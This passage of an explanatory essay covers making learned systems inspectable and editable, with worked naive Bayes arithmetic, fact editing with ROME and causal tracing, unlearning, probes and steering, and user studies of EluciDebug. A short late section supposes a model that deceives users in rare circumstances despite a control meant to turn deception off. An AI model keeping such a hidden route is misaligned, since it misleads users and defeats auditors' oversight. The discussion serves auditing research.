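# Making adaptive learning systems inspectable and changeable without explaining them completely

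## What it means to show a learned system in a form people can change

An adaptive learning system is software that keeps changing its behaviour after release by learning from new data or from its users. Recommendation feeds, junk-mail filters and tutoring programs are common examples. The system's learned state is everything it has learned and acts on, such as numerical weights, word counts, a user profile or stored notes. Most products hide this state. People see the recommendation or the sorted mail, and when it is wrong they can react to that item, but they do not find out what the system had learned or whether their reaction changed it.

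A modifiable form is a readable presentation of part of a system's learned state that people can change, and changing it alters what the system does. An edit is a change that a person makes through such a form. Much of the research on this problem aims instead to explain why a system did what it did, but even an excellent explanation can leave its reader with nothing to act on. A modifiable form can let someone correct the system even when most of it remains unexplained.

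### Adaptive and adaptable systems

Settings menus also let people change what software does, but they don't involve any learning by the software. In *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, Anthony Jameson (2007) distinguishes user-adaptive systems, which adjust to each person through some kind of learning or inference, from adaptable systems, which each person tailors by hand. A mail program is adaptable if the user writes the rule "put messages from Bob in the Bob folder", and adaptive if it tracks where the user files messages and predicts the folder for the next one.

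Gerhard Fischer explains in *Adaptive and Adaptable Systems* that adaptive systems require little effort from users but give them little control, while adaptable systems put users in charge but require them to do the work. People do not always mind this work. Jameson describes a field study of Microsoft Word 2000, whose menus hid commands that the user seldom chose. The researchers gave experienced users a version that let them add and remove menu items themselves. After several weeks, most preferred it, though opinions varied considerably.

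Many products combine the two. AutoCorrect, the spelling feature in word processors, once changed "EHR" to "HER" in a letter to EHR, an American funding agency, and the writer did not notice. Users can overrule such corrections in a list. I-EMS, a research prototype that Jameson describes, runs its learned sorting rules alongside any rules the user has written. A modifiable form goes further than a second set of rules because it lets users change the learned part itself.

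### A filter that sorts by ten words

Suppose a mail program sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball, by looking for ten words. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built a filter like this into EluciDebug, a prototype described in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). The arithmetic below uses invented counts.

The user has filed five messages in each folder, and in each folder the ten words occur forty times in all. "Stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, accounts for six of the forty in the hockey folder and none in the baseball folder. To estimate how typical a word is of a folder, the filter adds one to the word's count and divides by the total plus ten:

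- hockey: (6 + 1) / (40 + 10) = 0.14
- baseball: (0 + 1) / (40 + 10) = 0.02

The extra ones are a smoothing term. Without them, a word that never appeared in the baseball folder would reduce baseball's score to zero whatever else the message contained. "Stanley" favours hockey by seven to one. The filter multiplies the ratios for all the listed words in a message, counting a repeated word each time it occurs, then multiplies the result by the ratio of the folder sizes. The folders here are equal, so a message whose only listed word is "stanley" has an 87.5% probability of being classed as hockey. If the baseball folder held three times as many messages and the word counts stayed the same, the odds would drop to seven to three, a 70% probability of hockey.

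The terms that describe this small machine also apply to large ones. The words in this filter are input features, which are measurable properties of the input that a model uses. The model is the calculation with its numbers filled in. Training sets those numbers from examples, which for this filter amounts to counting. The numbers are called weights. According to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, weights are numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input.

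A complete explanation includes everything that affects the system's behaviour. For the filter, it would fit on a page and give the ten words and how the program chose them, the counts in each folder, the smoothing term, the folder sizes, the rule for multiplying, and what happens to all of these when the user files another message. A note reading "sorted into hockey because of 'stanley'" is true, but it leaves out the folder sizes and any word that counted against hockey.

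*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from formal logic to distinguish these qualities. An explanation is sound if everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth") and complete if it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). The note about "stanley" is sound but incomplete. An account that covered all ten words and both folders, but said that every word counts equally, would be complete but unsound. Both qualities come in degrees, and a designer can set them independently. An explanation is less sound if it presents a set of rules when the program really adds up weighted evidence, and less complete if it shows only some of that evidence.

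### What draggable weights add

A list of the ten words could replace the note. Each word has two bars beside it, one per folder, which the user can drag. If "detroit" happens to have appeared five times in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder, the filter treats it as three-to-one evidence for hockey. The user knows that Detroit has a team in each sport, so she drags the baseball bar up until the two are level. From then on, "detroit" counts for neither side.

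Without the bars, she would have to file more messages and wait for the counts to even out. That is slow and, unlike dragging a bar, doesn't specify which feature she means. Kulesza and Burnett's paper describes a user who moves a colleague's message about hockey into a sports folder and can only hope that the program learns from the topic, not the sender.

The word list doesn't fully explain the system's predictions because it omits the folder sizes, but editing it still works. If the baseball folder is three times the size of the other, a message containing only "detroit" will go to baseball with 75% confidence even when the bars are level. A user who doesn't know about folder sizes will look in the word list for a cause that isn't there. Whether that matters depends on how often the omitted information decides the cases people want to fix.

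With ten words the designer could simply add the folder sizes, but that isn't possible in larger systems. A filter may use 10,000 words, and a neural network has no list of words. It passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, each combining the numbers from the layer before. The network's weights determine how the layers combine those numbers, and training sets the weights through many small corrections. The intermediate numbers computed for a particular input are called activations. They differ from one message to the next, while the weights change only with further training. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, have billions of weights. In his slides *Issues Concerning AI Transparency*, Thomas Dietterich (2016) raised the possibility that some of what such systems learn has no short description, much as some theorems may have no short proof. If so,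 a complete explanation would be too long for anyone to read, and a designer has to look for parts of the learned state that can be shown truthfully and still connect to behaviour.

### Readable, and connected to behaviour

People must be able to read a modifiable form, and changing it must change what the system does. Either condition can hold without the other. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's recommender, calls roughly the same conditions "legible" and "consequential", and does not claim that all of the system's internal state is visible.

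The mail filter could print the sentence "You mostly get hockey mail" and let the user rewrite it, but the edit would achieve nothing if the filter kept sorting from the same word counts. Controls like this can still please people. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed with no control, a working control, or a "popularity" slider that only shuffled the posts. The sham slider raised satisfaction slightly, and only among those who used it. The effect was much smaller than in an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, but participants in that experiment had readily explained how posts that contradicted the setting actually fitted it. User satisfaction is therefore not evidence that an edit did anything, and someone has to check the system's behaviour.

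Raw weights have the opposite problem. Anyone with a copy of a model can change them, and the consequences can be drastic. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting a single weight to zero in Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, cut its score on a four-choice test from 80.3% to 25.6%, roughly what guessing yields. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing two of the largest weights changed the score only from 82.3% to 82.2%. Size is therefore a poor guide to importance. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B exceed those in OLMo-1B (1.20 against 0.83), yet zeroing them did no harm, while zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B wrecked the model. An editable spreadsheet of weights would let people change a model drastically without showing them which weights to change or how.

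Even an ordinary setting can be unreadable in practice if nobody can find it. Fischer recalls a rental car whose navigation system told him at every exit to leave the freeway, until he switched it off. The rental agent later explained that a previous customer had turned on "do not use freeways", an option deep in the menus. The option was in plain English and any driver could have reversed it, but nothing showed that it was causing the odd directions.

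### Where the idea came from

One lasting name for this problem is scrutability, from Judy Kay's *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces* (2001). A system is scrutable if it is built so that users can find out what it has inferred about them, why, and how to change it. Kay worked on user models, the explicit records that a program keeps about a person in order to adapt to them. In one of her scenarios, Jane wonders why her personalised electronic newspaper offers her certain stories. Kay wanted Jane to be able to look up the relevant entry in her user model and find what had produced it, perhaps her own high ratings of several children's films. Kay's main reason was that people should be able to feel in control, but she also cited the 1995 European data protection directive, which required that people get their data in an intelligible form.

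In *Learner Control*, Kay developed the idea for teaching programs and found that letting pupils inspect the program's model of them does not ensure that they can understand it. A pupil who looks at the record of her mathematics may find an entry for "minuend", the number from which one subtracts. If she does not know the word, she cannot judge or correct the entry. Kay therefore asked for overviews, help with the vocabulary, and tools that let people change the model experimentally, see what follows and undo the change. Her own user models were scrutable because her group had designed the representation for that purpose. A network that learns its own internal representation during training has no entries like "minuend" to look up.

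A separate line of work began with the training process. Usually, specialists built the model and people who knew the subject commented on it. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, describes biochemists who criticised a grouping of proteins at one meeting and saw the revised version at the next. Interactive machine learning shortens that loop. Each correction immediately changes one aspect of the model by a small amount, and the user sees the result before giving the next correction. Fails and Olsen brought the term into human-computer interaction in 2003 with Crayons, a program that learned to separate an image's foreground from its background while the user painted over the parts it had got wrong.

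Painting pixels gives a program examples, but it doesn't let people see or change what the program has learned from them, and people want that too. Amershi and colleagues report a 2007 study in which Stumpf and others showed people paper mock-ups of a mail classifier's explanations and invited any corrections they liked. The roughly 500 responses included proposals for different features and requests to give a feature more or less weight. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues concluded that rules learned from a user amount to a program, which that user may have to debug.

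In his 2016 slides, Dietterich asks whether the user can edit the explanation and cause the "right" changes in the classifier. His diagram shows the explanation as an approximation of the classifier, so an edit to the explanation has to be translated back into a change to the classifier. That is easy in the ten-word filter, because each bar shows a number that the filter uses. When one sentence summarizes millions of weights, many different changes to the weights would fit the edited sentence, and they would treat other inputs differently. Some would fix the case that annoyed the user but cause errors in many others she never looked at.

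One way round the problem is to have the system run on something readable from the start, as Kay's did. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, argued that recommenders could hold people's preferences as ordinary text. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) contrasts such a profile, from which a user can delete a mistaken dislike, with the vector of numbers that recommenders usually use instead. Most studies find these text-based recommenders about as accurate as existing ones, according to *SteerEval* (2026), but their main intended benefit is that users can see and scrutinise what the system holds about them. With a text profile, nobody has to translate an edit back into numbers by hand, though the recommender may not act on the words as the user meant them.

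### Who makes the change

The end user is the person the system serves, such as Jane or the owner of the mailbox, who wants better results and has little time to learn how the system works. The developer builds the system and faces Dietterich's questions about debugging, which are whether an engineer can find the cause of a failure and fix it without introducing new ones. The maintainer keeps the system working afterwards, often without having built it, and inherits every change other people have made. Fischer quotes the software company SAP advising its customers to return to the standard version wherever they can, because each of their modifications may need adjusting or rebuilding with every update.

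## Deciding how much explanation a change requires

The owner of the mailbox could correct "detroit" without knowing how the filter had chosen its ten words. Researchers working with language models have found that engineers can sometimes change a neural network without understanding it, or even the part that misbehaves. They have also found that learning what a network has learned does not always enable an engineer to correct it. Both findings contradict common assumptions, though understanding does matter for some purposes.

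### Changing a fact without finding it first

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must store that fact somewhere in its weights. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for where models store such facts. They also introduced ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights in one layer, and used the tracing results to choose that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing helps predict where an edit will work.

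Causal tracing compares several runs of the model on the same sentence. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers for its layers to process. On an ordinary run, in the example that Hase and colleagues give, "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle", and the probability drops to 0.001. Finally they repeat the noisy run, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers they paste in the activations from the ordinary run. If the probability recovers, those activations carried information about the fact. Suppose it climbs to 0.4, an invented figure. The tracing effect is the share of the loss that came back:

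(0.4 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001) = 0.43

Doing this for every token and layer produces a map of where the fact appears while the model works.

ROME changes a table of weights, W, inside one layer, treating the table as a memory. The activations for the subject serve as a key, k. Multiplying the key by the table gives a value, Wk = v, that carries what the model associates with the subject. ROME searches for a new value, v*, that leads the model to the desired answer, then adds a correction Δ to the table so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v*. The correction has "rank one", so it responds to a single pattern in the input and pushes the result in a single direction. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default because tracing results averaged over many facts had pointed to the early layers.

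Tracing results for individual facts often differ considerably from the average. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, and many traced mainly to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. These results barely helped predict which edits would succeed. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, though it should have been positive if edits work best where a fact is stored. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

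ROME rarely failed, which helps to explain these figures. At layer 6, its edits achieved on average 99% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability, and they achieved over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. There was therefore little variation in edit success for tracing to predict, and much of the variation explained by the choice of layer is probably the drop at the last one. But ROME's high success rate is also a reason to doubt the assumption, because if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, an engineer can overwrite a fact without knowing where it is stored.

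The result also held for other measures of success, other editing methods and a second model. Hase and colleagues then tried erasing and strengthening facts, where location might matter more. Across these variants, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variance explained. It helped most in an artificial task that added noise to the subject during editing, as causal tracing does. Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so a change at one layer can override what the others contribute.

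Later work mostly agrees, and adds a reason for caution about tracing itself. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the fact linking the Eiffel Tower to Paris traced to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the sentence was worded. These are only a few examples, but a result that changes with the wording is a poor basis for choosing a single layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found tracing more useful at a coarser scale. Averaged over many facts, it pointed to roughly the region where edits worked best. The match was not exact, so they chose the layers to edit by trying them.

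### Erasing takes more knowledge than overwriting

An edit can succeed on the question that prompted it and still leave the old information in the model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested for this in three models with seven to nine billion weights. They distinguished the layers that look up a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, from the parts that later turn it into an answer. For sports facts, they trained simple classifiers to identify the athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and took the lookup layers to be those where accuracy rose rapidly. They then retrained only those layers so that the model would give a different sport.

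Guo and colleagues also tested the edited models on the same facts as multiple-choice questions, and retrained them on half of the altered facts to see whether the other half came back. Edits to the lookup layers survived both tests better than edits guided by causal tracing or edits to the whole model. Choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than changing everything. The results confirmed the doubts about tracing, but they also showed that knowing which layers look up facts can make an edit more durable.

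Erasure is difficult to judge because nobody normally knows where a model stores a piece of information. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) avoids this problem by choosing the location in advance. The researchers trained models on the personal details of invented people, including phone numbers and driver's licences. They divided these people into six groups and let text about each group alter only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Existing methods for making a model forget mostly stopped the models from giving the details, but they largely changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. When the researchers directed a simple erasure method to the right weights, it erased the details thoroughly and withstood the attacks.

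Ordinary training leaves no such record of locations, so this success shows that knowing the location would be useful but doesn't show how to find it. A person can get a model to name a new chief executive without knowing where the fact is stored. Keeping a promise to delete someone's phone number from the weights is much harder, and the model's answers alone can't confirm that the number is gone.

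### Information that the output does not use

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) directly tested the opposite assumption, that understanding brings control, using 400 short patient cases. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 harmless. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45%. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to separate the hazards from the harmless cases. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case, was 0.982. The activations therefore contained information that the model's answers often did not reflect.

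Basu and colleagues tried to close the gap by steering, which means changing a network's activations while it runs without changing its weights. In Qwen they pushed the activations along directions that separated the detected hazards from the missed ones. They also used a sparse autoencoder to extract features, which are directions in the activations that respond to recognisable content, and raised the features most associated with hazards. Their other model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of named medical concepts that people can set by hand. The table gives the main results, with random changes for comparison.

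| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random push at layer 23, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
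| Qwen: push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Setting Steerling's hazard concepts did no better than setting random ones. The strongest steering of Qwen helped, but it left three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. The comparison covers only the hazards, so it does not show how many harmless cases the steered model began to flag.

The size of the gap is less certain than the failure to close it. Basu and colleagues calculated a gap of 53 percentage points by subtracting the share of hazards detected, 45%, from the probe's AUROC of 0.982, but the two measure different things. Their program for reading Qwen's answers also missed some warnings, and a better version raised the detection rate to 73%. Part of the AUROC may also reflect writing style, because a physician had written 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients.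 A probe that could recognise only which set a case came from would score about 0.83.

The sparse autoencoder was also at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained it only on the 400 cases. Larger autoencoders might isolate hazard features better. Still, a tool that detects errors can be useful even if it can't correct them. Basu and colleagues suggest running the probe alongside the model as a monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person.

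### What a working control proves

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a control that works can still be weak evidence of how the model thinks. Earlier researchers had selected 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, because their activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Nudging these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and the same kind of nudge to 16 random heads had far less effect.

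Wang and Veitch then replaced the nudge with the best edit they could find by training. With that edit, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time. Five worked just as well alone, and none of them had stood out as a place where truthfulness was easy to read. The original heads had looked special largely because the original nudge was weak.

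*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the point more generally. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it more polite, the experimenter has found a way to change its behaviour. Saying that the model represents politeness is a stronger claim, because it means that the direction matches something the model itself uses to produce polite text. The direction might instead mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or depend on a quirk of the test prompts. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

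The distinction affects how a designer should label a control. A slider marked "more polite" only has to make text more polite, which the designer can test on the kind of text users write. If a dial reports the model's "honesty", people are likely to treat the reading as a fact about the model. Whether the dial really measures honesty also matters in practice, because a control that exploits a quirk may stop working on new material.

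In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research on the insides of models by the decisions it makes possible. Their criteria include how precisely researchers specify an action and how well they show that it works. The action should also beat simpler options, such as rewording the prompt or training the model a little more. Beating them can be hard, since on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark the paper cites, those two options often steered language models better than methods built on the models' internal features. By this standard, Basu and colleagues' probe is promising as a monitor, though they did not test it as one, and their steering methods offer much less.

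Orgad and colleagues do not require all research to meet the standard immediately, since exploratory findings can become useful later. But it is a good standard for modifiable forms, because people usually open one to change something.

### A few readable points in an opaque system

A designer could also build the system so that people can read and change it at a few chosen points, and leave the rest opaque. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, calls these points checkpoints. Each holds a value that people can understand without extra tools, and the rest of the computation has to use that value. In Yang's example, a system handling a refund request shows the amount before paying it, so that a person can correct it.

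Yang argues that anything less than this is not enough. With an ordinary language model, people can reject a bad answer but can't correct the step that produced it, and the model's written reasoning may not reflect its actual computation. A single checkpoint shows only one stage of a long process. Yang also argues that making everything readable would reduce a network's capacity too much. A network can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, whose number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every direction had to carry one clear meaning, the number of concepts would grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

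Yang's paper proposes a design and includes no experiment, but Basu and colleagues' results give one way to test its argument. Steerling's concept layer is the kind of checkpoint Yang considers too weak, and Yang cites its failure as evidence that one checkpoint is not enough. Basu and colleagues' results suggest instead that the layer failed because information reached the output by other routes. Nearly all of the layer's concept values (99.92%) were below 0.01, and it contributed very little to the rest of the computation. Adding more checkpoints would not help if information could bypass them too.

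The number of checkpoints matters less than whether later steps can get their information from anywhere else. Yang's definition requires those steps to depend on the checkpoint, and the refund example meets that requirement if the payment program receives only the amount. Correcting the amount is then certain to take effect, but only for that refund. If the system misunderstands the refund policy, the next customer will also get the wrong amount unless the policy itself can be changed at another checkpoint.

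Some tasks may also not have suitable places for checkpoints. A refund has an amount that people can check, but judging whether a letter sounds sincere may have no comparable intermediate value. Yang acknowledges that existing systems of this kind handle narrow tasks, and that nobody has built a set of readable concepts as broad as a language model's range. A few well-placed checkpoints may be enough for people to stop a bad action in a system with few consequential steps, but the argument for relying on them is much weaker for open-ended conversation.

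### Where more understanding pays

Some researchers would avoid opaque models where the stakes are high. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in 2019. As Orgad and colleagues summarise it, she argued that researchers should stop trying to explain opaque models after the fact and concentrate on models that people can read directly. People can read the whole of a small linear model or decision tree, but an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model may leave out what caused an error.

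*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia by adding up 56 terms, each of which a doctor could view as a graph. One term lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, a lung disease that ought to raise it. The researchers, Rich Caruana and colleagues, checked the data and concluded that asthma patients had probably done well because they received prompt and aggressive treatment. The model could therefore have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who had not had that treatment. Because the terms were readable, the researchers could find this problem, which accuracy alone would not have exposed because the model was highly accurate on its test cases.

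A doctor could fix this by setting the asthma term to zero. That would remove the false reassurance, but asthma would then have no effect on the prediction, although doctors expect it to increase the risk. The alternative is to add a feature that records whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist and retrain the model. The graph helped the doctors find the problem, but they needed medical knowledge to recognize what was wrong. Choosing between the fixes also requires knowing about the treatment, which the graph does not show.

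The case for readable models is strongest with data like this, which has a moderate number of features that each mean something to the people concerned. Weld and Bansal report that readable models can then be about as accurate as opaque ones, but warn that they would lose their advantage if they had too many terms or terms that people misunderstand. Yang's objection about the number of concepts applies to language models, but hardly to a model with 56 terms.

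Understanding can help people control opaque systems too. Park and Jo studied language models that fill in blanked-out words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Edits worked when the new answer was a single token but deteriorated as answers grew longer, even though the edits were in the right place. Park and Jo traced the problem to having tuned the edit with the whole answer blank, whereas the model passes through stages in which part of the answer is already filled in. Including those stages in the tuning restored much of the lost performance, a fix that another search for the right layer would not have found.

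The evidence for end users is more limited. Weld and Bansal argue that people who understand why a system did something unwanted can give it better instructions. Kulesza and colleagues' trial of EluciDebug is consistent with this. Its users understood the mail filter better and corrected it more efficiently than users of an ordinary version. However, EluciDebug gave them both explanations and extra controls, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from understanding.

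Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that explanations could help developers make more targeted repairs when the cause of an error isn't obvious. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, anyone could guess that the colour and shape were to blame, but the causes of subtler errors are harder to guess. Buijsman concedes that this benefit may be partly wishful thinking, because developers can often do little with a diagnosis except retrain the system on different data.

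### Matching the explanation to the purpose

How much explanation a change needs depends on what the person wants to be sure of afterwards. The table is a guide to deciding whether a modifiable form will be enough.

| Purpose | Is a modifiable form enough? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a preference, such as "less hockey" | Yes | A check that the system's behaviour changed |
| Fixing a known error | Usually | Tests on reworded and similar cases |
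| Fixing a group of errors with an unknown cause | Sometimes | A diagnosis, and people who know the subject |
| Deleting private information from a network's weights | No | Attempts to recover it, and evidence of where it was |
| Showing that a hidden behaviour is absent | No | An account of every route to the behaviour |
| Justifying a decision to the person affected | No | Reasons that the person can understand and dispute |

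A change to suit a user's preference needs little explanation because the user is the authority on that preference and can see whether the results improve. A known error provides a test case for the fix, but the person fixing it still has to check for side effects, meaning changes in behaviour outside the cases the edit was meant to affect.

Establishing that a behaviour is absent is much harder. People can use a modifiable form to reduce a behaviour they have found, but not to prove that there is nothing left to find. Suppose an auditor worries that a model would deceive its users in rare circumstances, and the developer offers a control that turns deception off. The control may work in every test, but the behaviour could have another route to the output, just as several separate heads could each make Wang and Veitch's model more truthful. Boglioni and colleagues' models had likewise stopped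 giving out information that was still in their weights. According to Orgad and colleagues, verifying that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is still largely an unsolved problem, even when the weights are public.

Justifying a decision can require explaining the reasoning behind it. Someone who has lost a benefit or an insurance claim may accept all the facts and still object to the reasoning, but only if they know what it was. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation, much as doctors use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Buijsman answers that a system's accuracy does not determine how good the final decisions are. He describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with help from a program that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, compared with 55.5% for people without the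 program, mostly because they kept their own answers when it disagreed. Adding explanations with current methods has often failed to improve such results.

Letting people edit the system's record of them would correct wrong facts, but not faulty reasoning. Buijsman recommends giving the opaque system a role in which it never has to justify a refusal. At one health insurer, a program approves claims that score above a threshold and passes all the others to an employee, who assesses them without using the program. If the employee rejects a claim, the claimant can ask that employee why.

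## Offering direct edits to simple models

Some models are simple enough that a screen can show the actual numbers they calculate with. Changing a number on the screen then changes the model, so nobody has to translate an edited explanation back into weights, which was Dietterich's difficulty. Word weights, curves and short rules can work this way. This requires a model with few inputs, in units that people understand. Even then, an edit can have unexpected effects.

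### Dragging a word's bar

EluciDebug's mail filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. The calculation already shown for "stanley" can be written as a formula, in which Kulesza and colleagues let users change one term:

Pr(word | folder) = (p + F) / (P + T)

F is the word's count in the folder, and T is the total for all the words the filter uses. The smoothing term p is normally 1, and P is the sum of the smoothing terms for all the words. When a user drags a word's bar up, the program raises p for that word in that folder, which in effect adds imaginary occurrences of the word.

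Suppose the filter uses ten words, which occur 200 times in all in each folder. "Ice" occurs three times in the hockey folder and once in the baseball folder, and every smoothing term is 1. (These counts are invented.)

- hockey: (1 + 3) / (10 + 200) = 0.0190
- baseball: (1 + 1) / (10 + 200) = 0.0095

"Ice" favours hockey by 2.0 to one. The user knows that it is much better evidence than that and drags the hockey bar up until the smoothing term reaches 9. The other nine terms are still 1, so they now add up to 18:

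- hockey: (9 + 3) / (18 + 200) = 0.0550
- baseball: 0.0095, as before

The ratio is now about 5.8. If the folders are the same size, the probability of a message being about hockey when its only listed word is "ice" rises from 67% to 85%.

The edit also affects words the user didn't change. The bottom of the hockey fraction has grown from 210 to 218, so every other word's hockey probability drops by almost 4%. The drop is small for one word, but it compounds because the filter multiplies the words' probabilities together. If a message contains ten listed words, none of them "ice", and was equally likely to be hockey or baseball before the edit, it now has a 59% probability of being baseball. If the number of imaginary occurrences stayed fixed, both the edit and this side effect would fade as the folders filled up, but EluciDebug rescales that number whenever the user files another message,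 so both persist.

### Seven principles for the screen

Kulesza and colleagues built EluciDebug around seven principles, which also guided their choice of model. They wanted a model that could respond to corrections immediately and that they could explain on screen without simplifying it.

| Principle | What EluciDebug does |
|---|---|
| Be sound | Sizes each word in a message by how strongly it favours one folder, and charts the folder sizes |
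| Be complete | Lists every word the filter uses, and shows its confidence in each prediction |
| Don't overwhelm | Starts with only ten words |
| Be actionable | Lets users drag bars and add or remove words in the list itself |
| Be reversible | Offers unlimited undo |
| Always honour feedback | Applies both filed messages and dragged bars to the model |
| Show small changes | Marks each rise or fall with an arrow, and shades messages whose predicted folder has changed |

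The arrows would show the user the side effect of the "ice" edit, a drop in confidence on messages that do not mention ice. As the user types a possible new word, EluciDebug also shows how many messages contain it, so the user can avoid adding one that rarely occurs.

A complete explanation of a model is usually long. Kulesza and colleagues kept theirs short by making the model smaller instead of leaving out details. They limited the model to the ten words that best separated the two folders, after finding that using more, up to fifty, did not improve accuracy. A short list could therefore include every word the model used.

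### What people achieved with the bars

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Everyone began with ten filed messages, five for each sport, and 1,185 unfiled ones. They had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Forty people used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only file messages.

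The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of messages the filter puts in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the filter finds. The filters of EluciDebug's users averaged 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the other group, although EluciDebug's users filed only 47 messages each and the other group filed 182. EluciDebug's users also removed about seven of the original ten words from the word list and added 34 or 35. Each of their actions improved the score about twice as much as an action by the other group.

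They also scored 52% higher on a test of how the filter worked. Most of the gain came from recognising that words with no obvious connection to a topic could still count as evidence for it. They learned much less about folder sizes, even though EluciDebug charted them beside every prediction. They scored 1.8 out of 8 on those questions, and most people in both groups got none right. Displaying information makes an explanation more complete, but people may still not take it in.

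The accuracy result depends on the short word list. EluciDebug's users had about 36 words by the end, while the other group's filter always used ten. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the scores using every word in the messages each person had filed, the order reversed. The group that could only file messages scored 0.94, and EluciDebug's users scored 0.87.

This second comparison used only the filed messages and ignored the dragged bars, so it does not show that the word edits did harm. It does show that keeping the word list short enough to read can lower the model's score. The same 182 messages gave a score of 0.77 with ten words and 0.94 with all the words. For an equal number of actions, the filing group never did better, so direct edits remain attractive when examples are scarce or slow to label. But the word controls may also have discouraged people from filing. Three of EluciDebug's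 users filed no messages, while everyone in the other group filed at least 56. An interface with word controls should remind people that filing messages helps too.

An earlier prototype, AutoCoder, gives more reason for caution. It learned to label passages in transcripts from research studies, and users could highlight words for it to treat as strong evidence. Kulesza and colleagues tested four versions with 74 people. In three of them, many corrections reduced accuracy, and the program was no more accurate overall than one that learned from the labels alone. In the fourth, corrections improved accuracy by 18% on average, though individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. That version added a chart of the program's confidence in each label and a bar showing how often it used each one.

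Those displays show the program's output, not its reasoning, which suggests that people edit better when they can see results. The displays are not sufficient, however, since one of the three unsuccessful versions had them too, along with more details of the program's logic. The researchers suspected that this version put too much on the screen.

Few other researchers have let people change a text model's parameters directly. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies in which people corrected such models after seeing explanations. Only four studies applied the corrections directly to the parameters, and all four used naive Bayes. The rest changed the training data or the training process, so the effect of a correction depended on what the model learned next.

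### Curves instead of weights

One weight per input is too crude for many measurements. Both a high and a low body temperature can be signs of danger, and no single weight can express that. A generalised additive model gives each input a curve instead, and adds up the values it reads off the curves:

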